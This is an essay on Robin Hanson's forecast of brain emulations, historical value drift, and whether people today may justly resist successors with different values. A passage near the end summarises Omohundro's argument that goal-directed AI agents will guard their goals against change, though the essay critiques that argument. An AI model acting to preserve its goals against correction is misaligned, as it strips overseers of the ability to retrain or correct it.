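# Digital Descendants with Different Values, and Whether Resisting Their Future Is Justified

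## What is the conflict between people today and their possible digital descendants?

Digital descendants are future minds that would run on computers and come from present-day humanity, through the copying of human brains, deliberate design or inherited culture. The ethical debate about them concerns values, which are the things someone cares about for their own sake and judges the world by. Thinking that a life without friends would be poor, however comfortable, is a value, while wanting a coffee is only a passing want. Suppose that humanity's successors, meaning whoever lives later and shapes the world, will hold values that people alive now find repellent. People alive now could resist by trying to prevent that future, delay it or change its course. The dispute is over whether such resistance would be justified.

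*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most detailed picture of such successors. It describes *ems*, short for emulations. To make one, engineers scan a particular human brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the model responds to the world much as the original person would. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared this to moving an old program onto a new computer. Programmers write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the program runs without anyone having to understand how it works. An em that woke the day after the scan would remember being the person who went in for it, and would need convincing that it was the copy.

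As of 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly brain and simple models that run on them. But nobody has uploaded a fly, as Patrick Mineault stressed in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) after a wave of online demonstrations. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May, reports that scientists think full emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away, and emulation of a human brain probably a few decades away.

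Hanson guessed that ems would be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, which now looks unlikely. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of this in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to get there earlier. The sample probably leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously. Ems are still the best case for thinking about values because they start out as particular human beings, so a disagreement with them can't be attributed to a non-human mental design.

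### Life among the ems

Most of the forecast follows from two abilities that biological people lack. An em can copy itself exactly, and it can run faster or slower depending on how much hardware someone pays for.

Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, gave the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which could find one very good programmer and copy her instead of finding a thousand. Competition of this kind would leave most ems copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. Because labour would be so easy to multiply, pay would fall close to subsistence, which for an em means the cost of its computer, power and cooling. Most ems would work for half or more of their waking hours and barely cover that cost.

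The most obvious loss is leisure, along with the hope that growing wealth will free people from toil. In a review that shares the title of Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, a blogger with the pen name Socrates (2016) called the result "an efficiency utopia" and complained that its inhabitants live to work. Human variety would also shrink, since Hanson told Fitch that a few hundred human types might end up supplying most of the world's labour. This didn't bother Hanson, who sees humanity as a wide concept and thinks the em economy would merely emphasise some parts of it over others. Em poverty would also lack most of what makes poverty miserable now, because ems would spend most of their time in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, sickness, dirt or pain. Hanson expects them to love their jobs, because employers would seldom copy anyone who didn't.

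Short-lived copies conflict with a deeper conviction, that every death matters. An em with a few hours' work to do can split off a copy, which Hanson calls a spur, to do it. When the task is done, the spur ends or retires to a far slower speed. In one of the book's examples, as Fitch retold it, a plumber makes a hundred spurs to get through the day's jobs. In the evening most of them retire, and the plumber who had the most constructive day carries on. At any moment most ems would be spurs. Many people today would see this as close to a daily massacre. Hanson expects ems to ask instead, "Do I want to remember this?", and to worry much more about somebody stealing a copy of their mind than about one copy ending. He has noticed that listeners' indignation fades once he tells them that the spur will only slow down. He thinks this reassures them too much, because very slow ems would be like ghosts,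 out of touch, low in status and easy to ignore.

Ems could also run much faster than people, and Hanson puts the typical em near a thousand times human speed. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he estimated that the em economy would double roughly every month, while today's economy takes about fifteen years. A typical em would therefore experience a little over eighty years between doublings. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems.

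Democracy would work badly in a society of ems. If each em had one vote, anyone with money could create more voters, and would buy the cheapest and least capable copies. Hanson suggests that weighting votes by how fast each em runs might work. But running faster costs money, so a present-day democrat will see this as a proposal to give the rich more votes.

Children would become scarce in daily life because ems multiply by copying adults, and a single childhood can serve thousands of later workers. Hanson told Fitch that the early scans would probably destroy the original brain, and that demand for new minds to scan would soon shift from people at the height of their careers to younger, more adaptable ones. Companies would then ask the parents of very promising small children for permission to scan the children destructively. This conflicts more directly than almost anything else in the forecast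 with what people now think parents are for.

Ems would have less contact with nature, just as they would with children. They would crowd into a few hot, dense cities, about half computer racks and half cooling pipes by volume. They would enjoy visiting forests, but would mostly visit virtual ones because those are cheaper.

Hanson expects most biological humans to live comfortably on the margins, far from the em cities, on investments in an extremely fast-growing economy. But as Fitch pointed out to him, people with neither capital nor government support would die, and a collapse or revolution among the ems could kill the rest. Hanson hopes ems would respect human property because they rely on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He compares the change to what industry did to farmers, who still exist but no longer run the world. Even in the comfortable version, humans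 would lose self-government. They would have almost no part in the decisions that determined what followed the em era, and those decisions would be made by the descendants of only a tiny fraction of them.

People today and ems would disapprove of each other. Each past era has thought its own ways better than those of earlier eras, and Hanson expects the next one to do the same. He forecasts that ems will be more honest, conscientious, cooperative and law-abiding than people today, know themselves better and put less effort into showing off, so humans today might look idle, unreliable and vain to them. Ems could also object that humans tolerated hunger and disease in a world rich enough for billion-dollar prestige projects. They could add that most ems remember agreeing, before the copying, to the purpose of the copy, whereas no baby has agreed to the purpose of its birth. If near-subsistence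 wages bring back something like the conservative attitudes of farming societies, as Hanson suspects, ems would also find people today lax about marriage, religion and duty.

### A concession and a piece of advice

Hanson knew that many readers would recoil, and he addressed them in a passage that Alexander quoted at Slate Star Codex. He wrote that lives in the next era may differ from present lives as much as present lives differ from those of farmers, and that ems may appear to reject much that readers hold dear. He added that such readers may be tempted to fight to prevent the em future, perhaps because they want the industrial era to continue. He conceded that they may be right that rejecting it "holds them true to their core values," but he advised them first to "try hard to see this new era in some detail" as its typical residents would, to notice what those residents enjoy and take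 pride in, and to "listen to their criticisms of your era and values."

The concession is only that a person who fights the em future may be acting in line with what she most deeply cares about. The same was true of a seventeenth-century magistrate who hunted heretics out of sincere piety. The concession doesn't settle whether the person's values are correct, whether fighting would achieve anything, or whether she would be entitled to use the means it required.

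The advice is to look at the em world before deciding whether to fight it, and nothing in the passage forbids readers to fight it afterwards. Looking first can test for *reflective endorsement*, which philosophers use to mean approval that would survive full information and careful thought. A man who approves of a charity because he believes it feeds children does not reflectively endorse it if he would withdraw his approval on learning that it mostly pays for galas. Disapproval can fail the same test. Someone horrified by the em world may have been picturing grey barracks, and her horror may go away once she pictures the sunlit virtual cities and the workers fresh from a holiday. If it stays, she has learned something about how deep her objection is.

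The problem with asking the residents is that they are the product of selection, which is change that happens because the holders of some values survive, copy or compete better, whether or not the values are right. Employers copied these ems partly because the ems were content with the arrangement. How much their contentment proves is a separate dispute.

Hanson's aims are modest. "It's not my job to make you like it or dislike it," he told Fitch. He compared himself to a traveller back from a foreign country, who can't expect his neighbours to prefer that country to their own. At most, the traveller may persuade them that it is less bad than they had thought, and perhaps worth trading with.

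### Three questions that run together

A reader who says "this future is terrible and we have to stop it" is answering three questions: whether values will change this much, whether that would be bad, and whether people today may act to stop it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

Whether values will change this much is a question of fact. A change in the values of a person or of a line of successors is usually called *value drift*, whether or not the change is for the better. One example is the turn against slavery over the past three centuries, which almost everyone alive today is glad of. Hanson expects drift on a similar scale to continue, though he is only modestly confident in the em scenario. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall.

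Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan doubts the premise. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2016) that he sees "a largely constant human nature" in the literature of earlier eras, that he finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than modern ones, and that the same holds across cultures. This is a fair warning against exaggerating how different people were in the past, but the evidence bears on psychology more than on values. A modern reader can easily understand Shylock's rage in *The Merchant of Venice*, and may still be appalled that the Christians in the play force him to convert and think it merciful. Hanson also expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human psychological variation. Even if both economists are right that ems would be recognisable people, ems could still run a society that Caplan's readers would detest.

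Judging whether the change would be bad requires a standard. In *Choices*, his chapter on evaluation, Hanson starts with the one people already seem to use. He cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to judge possible societies of the year 2050. The respondents cared mostly about how honest, warm, caring and friendly future people would be, and hardly at all about wealth, freedom, pleasure or crime. Hanson suspects that people give such answers partly to show respect for social norms. Even so, the answers are a difficulty for anyone who rejects the em world out of hand, because ems as he describes them would do rather well on honesty and cooperation. Readers are repelled by the endless work and the disposable copies, but people don't mention these features when a researcher asks them about the future in general.

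Some people would reply that nobody now is in a position to judge future values. They argue that their ancestors would have been wrong to hate racial equality and secularism, so future values will probably be an improvement on today's. Alexander finds this infuriating. He thinks people can say it only because they imagine future values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalled an otherwise conventional science-fiction story in which rape was legal and objecting to it counted as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. The reply is meaningful only if the people making it would accept even that kind of change, and few would.

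A disagreement about what moral claims are underlies this conflict. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, "it is wrong to torture a child for fun" would remain true even if everyone came to enjoy watching it. *Moral anti-realism* denies that there are such truths. An anti-realist may say that the sentence about torture expresses the speaker's commitment, and she may hold that commitment as strongly as any realist. Alexander raised a version of this position when he asked whether a person could admit that his values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them, whatever the consequences, because they are his.

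How one describes a clash with ems depends on whether moral realism is right. If it is, at least one side is mistaken wherever ems and present-day people contradict each other, and value drift might mean learning moral truths or forgetting them. If anti-realism is right, no independent fact settles the disagreement, and whether the ems' future would be bad depends on whose values are used to judge it. That could be a reason to resist harder as easily as a reason to give up resisting, since there would be no moral truth for the successors to discover that might change their minds.

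The fact that a future would be bad does not automatically entitle people to stop it. Parents may think their adult daughter's new religion is a disaster and still have no right to lock her in the house. People may also sometimes hold off a change that is no worse than what they have. The speakers of a small language, for example, may protect it from a larger neighbour without having to show that theirs is the better language. Whether resistance is justified also depends a lot on what it involves. Hanson thinks that nothing less than worldwide control over reproduction would keep selection from deciding what comes next, and a person can loathe the em world without being willing to live under that control.

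## Why do values change from one era to the next, and do people see it coming?

Hanson bases his forecast of em values on a theory about why values changed in the past. He divides history into three eras by how most people made a living: foraging until about ten thousand years ago, then farming, then industry over the last few centuries. He thinks values changed from era to era mainly because people adapted to new situations, and much less because they made moral discoveries. If he is right, a new way of making a living should bring new values, whether or not anyone argues for them.

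### From foraging to farming and partly back

Foragers lived in wandering bands of about twenty to fifty people. According to Hanson, they shared the meat of large animals, settled problems by talking, and joined forces against anyone who boasted or tried to give orders. Humans lived this way for so long that their genes and culture adapted, and the band's norms came to feel natural.

Farming required behaviour that felt wrong: staying in one place, doing harder and duller work, defending property and deferring to people of higher rank. Ten thousand years was too short for genes to adapt fully, but humans already had an unusual capacity to adopt whatever norms their group enforced, and farming societies relied heavily on it. They pressed people harder to conform, and their religions had gods who cared how everyone behaved. People who grew up under this pressure came to value duty, self-control,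 marriage and respect for authority.

Wealth then weakened the pressure to be conformist and pious, which had worked largely through fear. A poor farmer who lost his neighbours' goodwill might have had nobody to turn to after a bad harvest, while an office worker with savings depends on neighbours much less. Hanson thinks that people who feel this safe go back to what comes naturally, and that this is why rich societies have moved towards equality, leisure, tolerance and sexual freedom.

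Work is an exception. Employees in rich countries accept close supervision, constant ranking and detailed orders that most farmers would have refused. Hanson argues that they accept these because refusing would cost them the income that pays for everything else, so people indulge forager tastes only where they can afford to.

*Forage vs Farm Future*, an early post on Hanson's blog, draws two different forecasts from the theory, depending on what happens to incomes. If people go on getting richer, they should become still more like foragers, and in the extreme case might wander in bands through forests that robots keep free of predators and famine. If competition drives incomes down again, as Hanson expects among ems, farming becomes the better guide. Ems would have no use for a farmer's love of the land, but an em society could find new uses for religion, honour and self-sacrifice, which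 helped farming societies get people to accept lives that felt unnatural to them. Hanson's example is a religious em that accepts deletion more calmly when a more efficient version of itself is ready. This would depend on the religion, since a belief that deletion is murder would have the opposite effect.

The weakest part of the theory may be its picture of the original foragers. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) challenges the common assumption that people lived in small, mobile, fairly egalitarian bands until ten or twelve thousand years ago. It stresses that foraging societies differ greatly and that treating recent foragers as models of ancient ones is risky. If some ancient foragers lived under chiefs, it is much harder to tell which norms humans find natural and which ones farming imposed.

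Caplan, who doubts that people have changed much over history, also disputes the link with wealth. He wrote at Econlib that income and conservatism barely correlate, because rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Most of the values that Hanson assigns to farmers are social, and that part of his theory is consistent with Caplan's claim. The economic part is harder to reconcile with it, because foragers were supposed to share readily, and if wealth were returning people to forager values, the rich should be unusually supportive of redistribution.

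Caplan's more general point, that human nature is largely constant, is a weaker objection to Hanson's theory than it seems, because the theory depends on it. People could hardly return to forager tastes after ten thousand years of farming unless those tastes had survived underneath. Caplan and Hanson disagree about how different two societies can be when the same kind of people live in both.

### Dreamtime and drift

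Hanson calls the present era a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people are rich enough to live by values that selection won't sustain. His main evidence is the birth rate. In farming societies richer people tended to have more children, and now they have fewer. Such behaviour is *maladaptive*, which in biology means only that it leaves fewer descendants in the long run. Hanson accepts that adaptive behaviour can be bad for the world, so the word is not a moral criticism.

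The idea goes back to an essay of Hanson's, quoted in *Dreamtime Drift*, which says that people in rich societies have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes," and can live long and happily while acting on wildly false beliefs. In the book he adds that foragers evolved to show off in times of plenty, which won them allies for hard times. Rich people have the same impulse and far more to spend on it. He suspects that much modern spending on medicine and education is this kind of showing off, though the people doing it sincerely believe they are doing something else.

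The dreamtime ends when living standards fall back to subsistence, and the em era would bring them much closer to that level. Some people who accept this forecast still want to act on their values for as long as they have them. The dreamtime argument doesn't show that they are wrong, because predicting that a value will die out is not a reason to give it up, just as predicting that a language will die out is not a reason to stop speaking it.

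Fifteen years after the dreamtime essay, Hanson decided that he had noticed cultures losing variety and facing less selection, but had missed that they were also changing faster from within. *Our Big Oops* explains the worry by comparing a culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only if her eyesight, steering and tyre grip are good enough for her speed and the bends ahead. Similarly, variety and selection must be strong enough to correct a culture as fast as it and its surroundings change, or it will stop being workable.

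Hanson argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours take its place. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, whose elites now share something close to a single world culture. Cultures now rarely die. People admire activists who push for large changes in values, mostly without asking whether the changes are adaptive. Technology and business still improve quickly because firms can try different things and many of them fail. The problem is with norms that individuals can't easily depart from alone, such as those about when to marry or how many children to have.

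In an interview about this argument, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson defines *cultural drift* as any change in a culture that has neither of two causes. The first is selection favouring one version of the culture. The second is its members following a programme that earlier selection built into them, much as animals change their behaviour with the seasons. The term is narrower than value drift, which covers any change in values, whatever its cause.

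He uses company cultures as a small-scale model. He told Rutt that most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones rather than from bad ones improving. Managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by fixing a broken company culture, yet they usually fail. Nobody has comparable power over a whole civilisation, or as strong a reason to use it well.

It is unclear where the return to forager values fits into this scheme. Hanson allowed in the interview that humans may have a built-in way of reacting to wealth, which would make the return a programme. *Our Big Oops* treats it as drift, a slide back to human nature once selection stops preventing it. It may be both, since a programme that evolved for a few good seasons might misfire when they last a lifetime.

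If present trends continue, Hanson expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would come to dominate the world within a few centuries. These groups double about every twenty years. Three centuries of that would multiply a group by about 33,000, so the projection depends on fertility staying very high, and on children staying in the group, for all that time. But even a much weaker version of the projection matters to anyone who hopes to save present-day values by preventing ems, because those values may be disappearing anyway. *Our Big Oops* says that ems would restore selection among cultures only if they were free to develop their own cultures, independent of human ones.

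### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris has a rival account, which began with an encounter on an archaeological dig near the Greek village of Assiros in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. One of the students asked the man why his wife wasn't riding, and he replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris was shocked, and the man evidently found the question silly.

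In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argues that values change with how societies get their energy. Energy sources limit how people can organise themselves, and each form of organisation rewards particular values. Morris concentrates on attitudes to hierarchy and violence. Foragers favour equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers favour hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels favour equality again and tolerate very little violence.

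*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes how values change. Foragers own little because they have to carry it, and anyone who is mistreated can leave, so hierarchy has trouble taking hold. Farmers have to stay put and divide up the work, and the societies that did this on a large scale, with people giving and taking orders, out-produced and out-fought their neighbours. Fossil fuels then gave an advantage to societies that let individuals use their initiative. Nobody had to plan any of this. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, The Humanist's review of Morris's book of the same name, quotes his reply to critics, in which he says that energy capture never made anyone adopt hierarchy, but that societies that moved towards it "reaped rewards."

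Hanson reviewed Morris's book on his blog in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, and was delighted to find his own three eras in it. Morris suggests that a fourth might begin by 2082, perhaps with emulations of everyone alive. But the two disagree about the present era. Hanson accepts that selection shaped the values of foragers and farmers, who were so poor that a small advantage could let one group wipe out another. He doubts that it shaped industrial values in the same way, because industry has lasted for fewer than a dozen generations, its wars have killed too few people to select strongly, and most people in it are too rich for a mistaken value to ruin them. Low birth rates are also hard to explain as an adaptation. Morris answers that the rich might still win in the end if their emulations are copied most. Hanson replies that even if this happened, it would be strange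 to think that low fertility developed to bring it about.

Hanson's review doesn't discuss a problem that violence poses for his claim that people are returning to forager values. If Morris is right that foragers tolerated violence, people returning to forager values should be growing more tolerant of it, but they have become much less tolerant. Hanson describes foragers as having norms against violence and not waging war. This resolves the problem only if his description is correct.

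Morris writes that if energy determines values, philosophers looking for a single perfect system of values are probably wasting their time, and the values people now hold dearest will probably stop being helpful fairly soon. The book includes a reply by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015). According to The Humanist, she objects that he has inferred from his history that real values don't exist. She holds that moral progress is real and is progress towards real values, and she wonders whether Morris thinks anything has moral value at all.

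In an earlier lecture, *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argued that evolutionary accounts of morality neglect people's capacity to do something because they think they ought to, which helps show what a history like Morris's leaves out. A woman who hides a runaway slave because she thinks slavery is wrong can believe Morris's account of why so many people of her time came to agree with her. But she can't replace her reason with his explanation, because "this attitude suits a coal-burning economy" gives her no reason to risk prison. People who hold a value can't regard it merely as an adaptation and go on acting on it in the same way.

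This is compatible with Morris's history, since a person's reasons and the historical causes of her having them can both be real. But it means his conclusion about moral philosophy needs more than history to support it. People's beliefs about the stars also changed along with their societies, and that doesn't show that there are no facts about stars.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Direct evidence about values covers only a few decades, and most of it comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries similar questions since the early 1980s. Hanson draws on analyses in which national values differ along two main dimensions. The first tracks wealth. People in poor countries put more weight on security, religion, marriage, patriotism and obedience, while people in rich countries put more on tolerance, self-direction, leisure and trust. The second runs from countries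 that stress small families and achievement, such as the United States, to countries that stress the wider community, such as Russia. It is independent of the first, so much of the variation in values has no obvious connection with wealth.

Morris used the survey to test his theory. He compared each country's score on a scale from traditional to secular values, which covers religion, family and authority, with the share of its economy outside farming. The less a country depended on farming, the more secular its values tended to be. But the economist Alberto Bisin (2017) points out in *The Evolution of Value Systems* that the relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.24. The non-farm share of the economy therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in countries' scores.

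Bisin also doubts that economic change drives changes in values. Hard work, thrift and a taste for enterprise may have helped England to industrialise, and industry then rewarded people who had them. The same correlation would appear if values drove economic change, or if each drove the other. The few countries that still depend heavily on farming have traditional values, but industrial countries vary widely on the scale from traditional to secular, so industry may make secular values possible without making them likely.

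In the models that Bisin prefers, parents work to pass their values on to their children, and the values a society ends up with depend heavily on those it started with. Two societies with identical economies can therefore hold different values indefinitely, and the values that prevail need not be the best available, even for running that economy. If the same holds for ems, their values would depend not only on subsistence wages but also on whose brains the engineers scanned first and what those people believed.

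Hanson reads the survey differently from Morris. He says that rich nations and successful people haven't displaced poor nations and unsuccessful people in anything like the numbers selection would need, and that the same people have instead changed their values as they grew richer. He infers that human values are conditional, so that one person would hold one set when poor and another when rich. The survey can't fully establish this, because each round samples new people instead of following the same individuals through life. Some of the change must come from the old dying and the young growing up with different views, which is neither selection in Hanson's sense nor people changing their minds.

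In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the survey to compare countries over time and found that their values had grown further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. Many poor countries became much richer over the same period. If wealth explained nearly all of the differences in values, one would expect these countries to have closed more of the gap with rich ones.

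For earlier centuries, Hanson has only his own rough test, in *Staying Like Foragers*. He asked three AI language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each as a move towards forager ways, farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes that the models could classify in the last century, 89 per cent went towards forager ways. The figures for the two centuries before that were 59 and 65 per cent, and for 1400 to 1726 it was 37 per cent. This fits his theory, since the shift begins at about the same time as industry. But the models both chose and scored the examples, and they were trained on the same histories and essays that gave Hanson the idea. "Forager" is also a loose label. The test is a reason to take the theory seriously for the twentieth century, but a rather weak one for earlier periods.

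### How people imagine later values

People mostly don't allow for this when they think about the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked some people how much their values, tastes and personalities had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected theirs to change over the next ten. At every age, people expected much less change than people ten years older reported. Memory may explain part of the gap, since people may exaggerate how different they used to be.

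Predictions about other people have a different bias. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) found that people expect others' opinions to move towards their own over time. People on opposite sides of a question expect this, so they can't all be right. The finding helps explain a common optimism about successors. Someone who thinks her great-grandchildren will be wiser than she is may be imagining people who agree with her.

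Hanson partly blames stories for leading people to underestimate how much values have changed and will change. Historical novels give people of the past more modern attitudes than they had, and science fiction gives people of the future attitudes closer to today's than they will probably have.

Even when people consider a changed society, they attend to only a few of its features. Bain and colleagues (2013) found that warmth and honesty mattered most to people judging the society of 2050. According to Hanson's summary in *Choices*, people cared a little about whether their successors would be modest, disciplined and attached to tradition, find life meaningful, treat one another as equals and look after the environment. Disease, poverty, terrorism and scientific progress mattered even less. Hanson suspects that such answers are partly for show, based on a psychological theory that people think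 about distant things more abstractly and that abstract thinking helps them make a good moral impression.

If he is right, the answers are a poor guide to how people would react to a real future. Warmth and honesty are also easy to imagine in almost any society. A slave-owning household may be affectionate and honest about money, and a forecaster who asked only about those traits would learn nothing about the slaves. People who judge the future by such traits can miss the changes that would upset them most, and may mistake a world that has dropped much of what they care about for a friendly continuation of their own.

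### Reasoning, selection and the end of slavery

Whether people should welcome a change in values depends a good deal on how it came about. Sometimes people change their values by reasoning, as when they notice a fact they had ignored, find that two of their convictions conflict, or meet an argument they can't answer. Selection can change a society's values just as much without anyone changing their mind. If households that prize obedience raise more surviving children than other households, and the children take after their parents, the society will become more obedient. A change by reasoning is at least some evidence that the new value is better, because people adopted it for reasons that others can examine, whereas a change by selection is evidence only that the value helped its holders to spread.

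The abolition of slavery is the hardest case to classify. At first sight, reasoning seems to have brought it about. Campaigners published arguments and testimony, people who had escaped slavery described what it was like, and large numbers of Britons with nothing to gain signed petitions. The philosopher Michael Huemer lists abolition, free speech and the end of colonial rule among the changes that many countries have converged on, and he takes this convergence as a sign that people are discovering moral truths.

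*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue at Slate Star Codex, replies with an analogy to the history of clothes. Rich people once wore elaborate clothes to show that they could afford them. After the Industrial Revolution almost anyone could, so such clothes no longer showed wealth and the rich turned to plain styles. Fashions converged without anyone discovering an objectively correct way to dress. Moral views may have converged in the same way, as a side effect of wealth, and the dialogue quotes Hanson in support. One of its speakers adds that Western countries spent about five hundred years acquiring colonies before they began giving them up, so an observer in 1750 who trusted the trend might have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism.

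Morris argues that slavery was "functionally necessary" to farming societies and declined when fossil fuels gave less hierarchical societies an advantage. Ranalli objects that many farming societies did without slaves, so slavery can't have been necessary. Morris explains slavery by the low return on extra farm labour, but Ranalli replies that a low return is a reason to employ fewer people, not to capture more. He sees slavery as a relationship of power that some people were able to impose on others. He also accuses Morris of confusing the kind of society that outcompetes others with the kind that anyone would want to live in. A society like ancient Rome may last for centuries without being good for its slaves.

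The cotton trade is also a problem for Morris's theory. The first great factories of the industrial age spun cotton, much of it grown by slaves in the American South, so for several decades industry made slavery more profitable. Argument had convinced many Northerners that slavery was wrong, but it hadn't been enough to free the slaves. That took a civil war, which the North won partly because it had superior factories and railways.

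Reasoning may therefore have produced new values, while selection determined which ones spread. Ranalli observes that Morris explains why some values spread but not where new ones come from, a question that biologists answer with mutation. Moral argument is one plausible source. People had objected to slavery long before the steam engine, without much effect, and wealth and power later helped to determine how far the objection could spread. The classicist Richard Seaford, another respondent in Morris's book, complains, in Bisin's summary, that treating values as adaptations misses their role in overturning established relations between classes. Abolition is a good example. Someone who learns today that wealth made abolition easier does not start to doubt that slavery was wrong, and a value that people hold for good reasons should survive the discovery of its causes in this way.

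Most of the change that Hanson forecasts for ems would come from selection. If employers copied the ems who were content to work, the population could become contented workers without anyone being persuaded that a life of work is good. Ems could still reason about how they live, and at a thousand times human speed they would have far more time to do it than humans have. But employers' choices about which ems to copy would also determine which ems did that reasoning.

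## Does staying true to one's values mean resisting a future that rejects them?

Hanson conceded that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. Anyone who wants to turn that concession into a case for resistance can start from what it is to value something:

1. To value something for its own sake is to want it to exist, or to want people to respect it, and not merely to want one's own wants satisfied.
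2. A future whose residents reject the thing will contain less of it, or show it less respect.
3. So anyone who values the thing has a reason to want a different future.
4. So anyone who could help to prevent that future has a reason to do so.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some desires matter only while they last. A woman may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, she loses nothing by staying on the beach. A father's wish for his daughter's safety is different. If she were in danger, he wouldn't accept a drug that stopped him caring about her, because his wish was about her, not his own peace of mind. According to the first premise, values are like the father's wish. If so, someone who values friendship won't be reassured to hear that people in a friendless future wouldn't miss it.

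The first premise includes both existence and respect because people value things in both ways. A journalist who values honesty might lie to get inside a company and expose its frauds, and the world might then contain more honesty. Another journalist, just as devoted to honesty, would refuse to lie. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty has a straightforward reason to prevent a less honest future, while someone who honours it has a reason to be honest but perhaps no reason to increase honesty elsewhere.

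The second premise is a prediction that could be wrong. Secular cities, for example, spend public money on cathedrals even though most of their residents have given up the religion. The word "less" is also unclear. Most ems would have little leisure, but trillions of them could together have more than humanity has now. Someone who cares about the total might welcome that, while someone who cares about how a typical life goes would not.

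Even if both premises are true, they provide only a reason to resist, which other people's rights may outweigh. How to weigh present values against those of successors is a separate problem.

### Gandhi's pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, popularised an example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. After taking it, Gandhi would kill without guilt and be glad he had changed. He refuses because he knows people would die, and he cares about them now. He gives little weight to the approval of the man he would become, since the pill would have produced it.

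The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A goal-directed agent chooses actions by predicting their results and judging them by its present goals. If it changed its goals, its future self would work for different results, which would usually look bad by its present goals, so it will try to keep the goals it has. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would do more damage than one that had merely lost interest in books, so the original has a strong reason to guard against the alteration.

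Omohundro allows for exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. The agent might have goals about what its goals should be. It might drop part of a long list of goals to save memory, if that part covers situations that will almost certainly never arise. It might also gain by acquiring a real desire for revenge, if others could see that desire and would leave the agent alone because of it.

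This argument explains why an agent would protect its goals, but it doesn't show that the agent ought to. A torturer has the same incentive to refuse a pill that would make him kind. People admire Gandhi's refusal because they share his view of killing, and few would admire the torturer's. The fidelity argument also doesn't show that an agent ought to protect its goals.

Agents that want to protect their goals may also struggle to do so. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, agrees that agents that judge actions by their results have a strong incentive to prevent their goals from drifting, but thinks this would be very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones. Hanson is also doubtful, pointing out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last almost indefinitely, but their values often change greatly.

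Gandhi knows what the pill would do to him, and he has to refuse it only once. Scott Alexander's *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012) describes a slower version, in which each pill weakens Gandhi's reluctance to kill by only one per cent and comes with a million dollars. He might take one, since he would still be almost entirely a pacifist and could do a lot of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less of a pacifist, and so slightly readier to take the next. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should choose a stopping point in advance and find some way to hold himself to it. The slower version fits the em case better, because a society that changed its values over several generations might never face a single choice that anybody would refuse.

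### Binding a later self

Parfit describes a man who tries to hold himself to his values in this way. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who asks for the land as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

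Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound by her promise. She gave it to the young man, and only he could release her from it. If she sees her husband as a different person now, he can no more release her than a stranger could, and she is rather like someone who made a promise to a friend who has since died.

The young man seems to need two incompatible views of his older self. If the older man is the same person, the young man has bound only himself, as people do when they sign a contract or ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. But then the older man should also have a say, since it is his life too. If the older man is a different person, the young man has arranged to take someone else's estate. Parfit's own theory makes the young man's position harder to defend, because Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which can weaken over the years. He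 concluded that people should treat their distant future selves with some of the consideration they owe to others. The more the older man has changed, the harder it is for the young man to justify controlling him merely by saying "it's my life".

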